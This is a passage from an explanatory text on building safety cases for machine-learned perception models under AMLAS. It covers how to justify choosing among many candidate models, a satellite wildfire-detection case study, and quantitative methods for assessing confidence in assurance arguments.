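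This rule is weaker than the one in AMLAS, which also hides the verification data from developers. A team could test 100 candidates on the same pictures, release the one with the highest score and still obey the ban on training with test data. The text doesn't mention the number of candidates, and the AMLAS verification instructions don't limit the number of attempts. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence for road vehicles, among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

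In aviation, binding rules are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this work builds on the agency's existing guidance for machine learning and responds to the EU's AI Act.

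The AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. It doesn't specify how many models a developer may evaluate on the same testing data, or how to adjust the result if they evaluate several.

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to a budget in its non-binding 2022 guidance on software that helps radiologists find signs of disease. The guidance discourages manufacturers from testing repeatedly on the same cases, and says those who want to do so should show developers only summary results, log all access to the data, and set a small fixed limit on how often they use each case. These measures restrict how much developers can learn from the test data, but an assessor wouldn't learn from them how many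 candidates failed before one passed. A team working under Automotive SPICE could supply that information by including the number of attempts, and the pass mark for each, in its criteria for ending the tests.

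## Writing the safety argument for the chosen model

Once the team has chosen a model, it has to explain to an assessor why the model's development and selection were sound. AMLAS provides a template for this explanation, the model-learning argument pattern. The pattern is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing safety arguments. Labels beginning with G mark claims, or "goals", and labels beginning with J mark justifications.

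### The claims about development

The table paraphrases the pattern, which has no claim numbered G4.4.

| Label | What the team claims or justifies | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model was sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model satisfies the safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results |
| J4.1 | Those results indicate that the model satisfies the requirements | The team's written reasoning |
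| G4.3 | The development approach was sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate for the requirements | Model development log |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters are appropriate for them | Model development log |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate for them | Model development log |

For the stop-sign detector, the team could support G4.5 by recording that YOLO has worked in other self-driving cars. G4.6 needs a record of how the team tuned the model, and G4.7 covers the team's decisions in each round of training and its choice of software tools. All three claims depend on the same log, so an incomplete log weakens all of them.

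G4.2 covers only the model's performance on the internal test data, so a model that scores 96% on those data satisfies G4.2 for a 95% requirement even if its true detection rate is below 95%. The team has to use J4.1 to justify inferring the model's performance on other pictures from that score. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to justify that the results are "sufficient to indicate that the ML safety requirements are satisfied", but they don't explain what would make results sufficient.

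In the verification argument, the team makes a stronger claim, that the model satisfies a particular safety requirement (G5.1). The team has to show that verification was independent of development (G5.2). It also has to show that the model meets the requirement on the verification data (G5.3), or prove mathematically that it meets a formal version of the requirement (G5.4), or both. If the team relies on tests, Paterson and colleagues also expect it to argue that the data are good enough to check what the requirement was meant to achieve, and that the test computer is sufficiently like the one in the car.

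The two arguments also have different places in the safety case. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023), the claim that the model meets its requirements rests directly on verification. The model-learning argument joins the diagram at an "assurance claim point", which marks a separate argument for having confidence in part of the diagram, in this case the model itself. A poor model-learning argument therefore doesn't refute the claim if verification is strong. It matters more where verification is weak, such as in a condition with few pictures.

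### The missing number of candidates

Hawkins and colleagues forbid developers to use internal test data to create a candidate, but also tell them to test many candidates on those data and select the best. Developers can follow both instructions if they fix the list of candidates and test it once, because the data then influence only the choice. The instructions conflict when there is a second round. For example, if developers collect more sunny pictures because the internal test exposed a weakness in bright sunlight, the test has influenced the next candidate's training data, even if no test picture entered the training set.

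The guidance on model learning doesn't require the team to report how many candidates it tested or to correct the results for that number. Paterson and colleagues added neither requirement in 2025, although their example has many candidates. The text on G4.7 comes closest, because it mentions "the development of multiple models" and calls for the reasons behind decisions about the process. A careful team might report the number of candidates there.

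But G4.7 and G4.2 are on separate branches of the argument, so an assessor who follows the branch about test results could accept the chosen model's score without learning that there were other candidates. J4.1 is the best place to state the number of candidates, because how strongly the score counts as evidence depends on that number. A team can add it there without changing the AMLAS pattern.

### Two justifications for the same model

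Suppose the team with 100 candidates chooses candidate 37 (all the figures here are illustrative). A weak J4.1 might read:

> Candidate 37 detected 98% of stop signs in ordinary conditions and 97% in varied conditions. Both scores exceed the required 95%, so the model satisfies its performance and robustness requirements.

A better one would read:

> We trained 100 candidates and tested each once on the internal test data, in a single round. We have trained none since. Each test picture shows a different sign. Before the test, we froze the candidates and wrote down the scoring rule, the pass mark and the rule for the final choice. The safety engineer holds the dated record. To pass, a candidate had to detect at least 1,932 of the 2,000 signs in each of two groups, ordinary pictures and varied pictures. From those that passed, we would choose the one with the largest margin in its weaker group.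 We set the pass mark using an exact binomial calculation with a Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates, so the chance that any candidate with a true detection rate below 95% in either group would pass is at most 5%. The mark was reached by 47 candidates on ordinary pictures, 12 on varied pictures and nine on both. The internal test report lists all 100 scores. We chose candidate 37, which detected 1,958 ordinary signs and 1,941 varied ones. Its smaller margin was nine signs, and the runner-up's was six. These scores probably overstate its performance, because we used them to choose it. We claim only that its true detection rate is at least 96.5% in ordinary conditions and 95.5% in varied ones. We calculated these bounds to hold with 95% confidence for all the candidates and both groups together. Candidate 37 detected 487 of 500 signs in heavy rain (2.4 points above 95%), 647 of 667 in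 darkness (2.0 above), 637 of 667 mostly hidden signs (0.5 above) and 474 of 500 in heavy fog (0.2 below). We make no separate claim about any of these conditions. We have asked the verification team to test heavy fog separately.

The short version has the same conclusion, which is right in this case if the robustness requirement applies to the average over varied conditions. But the team could have written the same two sentences after testing 10,000 candidates over a dozen rounds, even though the scores would then have been much weaker evidence.

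The short version also leaves out the result in heavy fog. If the requirement applies to every condition separately, the test results don't show that candidate 37 meets it. They don't clearly show that it fails either, since a detector with a true rate of 95.5% in heavy fog would score this low or lower on 500 pictures about a quarter of the time. An assessor who reads the longer version can ask whether the car should drive itself in heavy fog before verification settles whether candidate 37 meets the requirement there.

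### What an assessor should ask

The team wrote the longer version too, so an assessor should check it against the team's records. These questions cover the points most likely to change the conclusion:

- How many models has anyone run on the internal test data, including abandoned ones? The test computer's own records are a better source than the team's report.
- How many rounds of testing were there, and what did the developers see after each? If they saw which signs a model missed, no simple correction will make the next round's scores reliable.
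- What shows that the team fixed the pass mark, the scoring rule and the selection rule before the test?
- Did the exact file that is going to verification produce these scores, with the same confidence threshold?
- How many different signs do the pictures show, and do any of those signs also appear in the development data?
- How many of the labels are wrong, and how does the team know?
- In which condition did the model do worst, and how many pictures of that condition were there?
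- Which candidate would have won under another reasonable rule, and why did the team prefer its own?

If the answers are poor, the internal scores are weak evidence and the safety case depends more heavily on verification, though this doesn't prove that the model is unsafe.

### How the wildfire-alert case documented its choice

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues applied AMLAS to software that detects wildfires from small satellites. A neural network marks the burning pixels in each image, and the satellite sends an alert to the ground. The network has to detect 95% of real fires, raise no more than 52 false alarms a month, and mark nothing six pixels or more outside the real fire. To meet the robustness requirement, it has to do all this across a list of land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

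The safety case explains the type of model and its settings well. The developers chose U-Net, a network design that classifies every pixel, because it had already detected fires successfully on a large data set. Their first version used 128 × 128 pixel tiles and missed significant areas of fire, so they switched to 48 × 48. They also compared two training algorithms and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, from 0.1 until they found that 0.01 worked best. They recorded and justified these decisions in a development log.

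The case gives much less detail about the choice between finished candidates. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues say they selected the best one by testing the candidates on internal test data, but they report scores for only one model and don't say how many they tested.

On 1,000 labelled tiles, this model had eight misses and no false alarms. A tile counted as a miss if the IoU between the fire the model marked and the labelled fire was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if the IoU for the rest of the tile was below 0.99. The developers chose these cut-offs by analysing the IoU scores, so their definition of a failure may have depended on the results. They also compared the model's output with the images by eye for 1,428 unlabelled tiles from Oregon, where they planned to use the system, and found no missed fires.

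They concluded from eight misses in 1,000 tiles that the model had detected 99.2% of fires. But the requirement concerns the share of fires detected, so the calculation should leave out tiles without a fire. If fewer than 160 of the tiles contained a fire, the model would fail the 95% requirement.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. Even if the tiles were independent, finding no false alarms in 1,000 tiles would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3% per tile. The satellite takes a 2,100 × 1,575 pixel image, or about 1,435 tiles, every five seconds. A rate of 0.3% would produce about four false alarms in every image, but the limit is 52 a month.

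Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues compare the internal results with each performance requirement but not with the robustness requirement. When the model was tested on verification images collected by another organisation, it failed on all the urban ones, mostly through false detections. The developers decided that the safety case should list cities as a limitation on the model's use. Separate internal scores for each land type might have revealed the problem earlier, but errors in the labels could have hidden it. The development data and the labelled test tiles came from the same data set, in which some hot urban surfaces were probably labelled "fire", so a model that had learnt this mistake would have been marked correct for repeating it.

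### Justifying the choice in words

Like most safety cases, the wildfire case justifies its development choices in prose. Prose can cover matters that no test measures, such as why experience with an autonomous truck is relevant to a car. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates that make such reasoning easier to check by separating each claim, its evidence, and the argument connecting them.

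Even a well-organised argument in words can be vague. Lee and colleagues point out that different organisations may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". The word "sufficient", used throughout the AMLAS patterns, has a similar problem, because two assessors can agree that the evidence is sufficient while having very different amounts of doubt.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) object that existing safety cases, including those that follow AMLAS, describe flaws in the data without quantifying them, and they show how to include such flaws in a calculation. In their example, a stop-sign recogniser may, at most 0.2% of the time, miss a sign without warning the car, and the team must show this with 99.99% confidence. If the test data are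 perfect and the car never leaves the conditions they represent, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 pictures.

They then relax these assumptions. Write t for the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, o for the probability that the car is outside its intended conditions, and d for the share of misses that the system detects while driving. If the recogniser always fails outside its intended conditions, the probability of an unsafe miss is at most

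t × (1 − o − d) + o

If o is 0.05% and the system detects none of its own misses, t can be at most about 0.15%. If the system detects 30% of them, the limit rises to 0.21%.

Wrong labels have a larger effect in this example. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a real miss, so the team has to add the share of wrong labels to the miss rate. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the recogniser must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

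Kläs and colleagues assume that developers haven't used the test data to train or optimise the model, so their calculation doesn't cover choosing among candidates. A team could extend it with a Bonferroni correction, which for 100 candidates would lower the limit from 149 misses to about 136, a much smaller change than the one for wrong labels. Wrong labels also matter for candidate 37, whose lower bound in varied conditions is 95.5%. If more than 0.5% of the labels for those conditions were wrong, the team could no longer support a claim of 95%.

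Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues against relying on such a calculation alone, because a measured failure rate depends on how often each situation appears in the test, and nobody knows exactly how often a car will meet each one on the road. He recommends combining measured rates with evidence about why the model fails and how well the rest of the system copes when it does. Kläs and colleagues also have to rely on expert judgement for some inputs, such as the probability that the car is outside its intended conditions.

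### Putting numbers on the whole argument

Other researchers try to calculate confidence in a complete argument, including the parts that rest on judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this for part of an argument that an advanced AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The part had seven components, and the argument needed all of them to hold. The researchers combined the components in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities that each component is right, and the other adds up the doubts about them. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each component:

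0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially where a component concerns future events. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts. This may produce the same answer each time, but that answer can still be wrong. They found the exercise useful mainly because it can improve the safety case.

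Multiplying confidence levels also works badly for the AMLAS pattern. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of G4.2, J4.1, G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 would get only 77% for the whole argument, but these parts aren't independent, since three of them rest on the same log. They also differ in importance. An odd choice of model type does little harm if strong tests show that the resulting model works, whereas a mistake in J4.1 could make the test results almost worthless.

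Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a method that can represent such differences. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

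disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose the claim is that candidate 37 will detect the next sign in varied conditions, and each test picture counts as one piece of evidence. With 1,941 detections and 59 misses, belief is 0.970, disbelief 0.029 and uncertainty 0.001. These formulas do not account for how the team chose the model, so they would give the same figures if candidate 37 had been the only candidate.

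The method has a separate place for that information. Herd and colleagues require an opinion on every step of the argument, stating how likely the conclusion is if the evidence holds and how likely it is if the evidence doesn't. In the AMLAS pattern, J4.1 justifies the step from the test results to the requirements. If we leave uncertainty aside, the calculation is ordinary conditional probability. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the team recorded the scores correctly, and would give the model a 50% chance of meeting its requirements if the scores were wrong. After reading the full justification, she puts the chance that correct scores mean an acceptable model at 97%. After reading only the weak one, she puts it at 60%. Her confidence in the conclusion is then:

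full justification: 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.965

weak justification: 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.599

The calculation shows that J4.1 matters far more here than the small risk of a recording error. But the 97% and 60% are her own judgements, and another assessor might choose very different figures.

A simpler approach is to count doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the framework that Barrett and colleagues used, ties confidence to the number and severity of the doubts that the team has considered and resolved. A "Baconian probability" records only the count, so a team that has resolved nine of ten doubts writes 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this notation doesn't define how much each resolved doubt should raise confidence. The figure would be the same whether the remaining doubt was a spelling mistake in the log or 500 unreported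 candidate models. A team could also improve the figure by listing many trivial doubts and resolving them.

According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, have argued that no single attribute or measurement can capture confidence. For the chosen stop-sign detector, it is more useful to give numbers for things the team has counted, such as candidates, missed signs or wrong labels. The team can defend the model type and the development process in words, and should list each unresolved doubt with its likely effect on safety. An assessor who wants an overall probability can still calculate one, and should then vary the judgements behind it to see which could change the decision to release the model.
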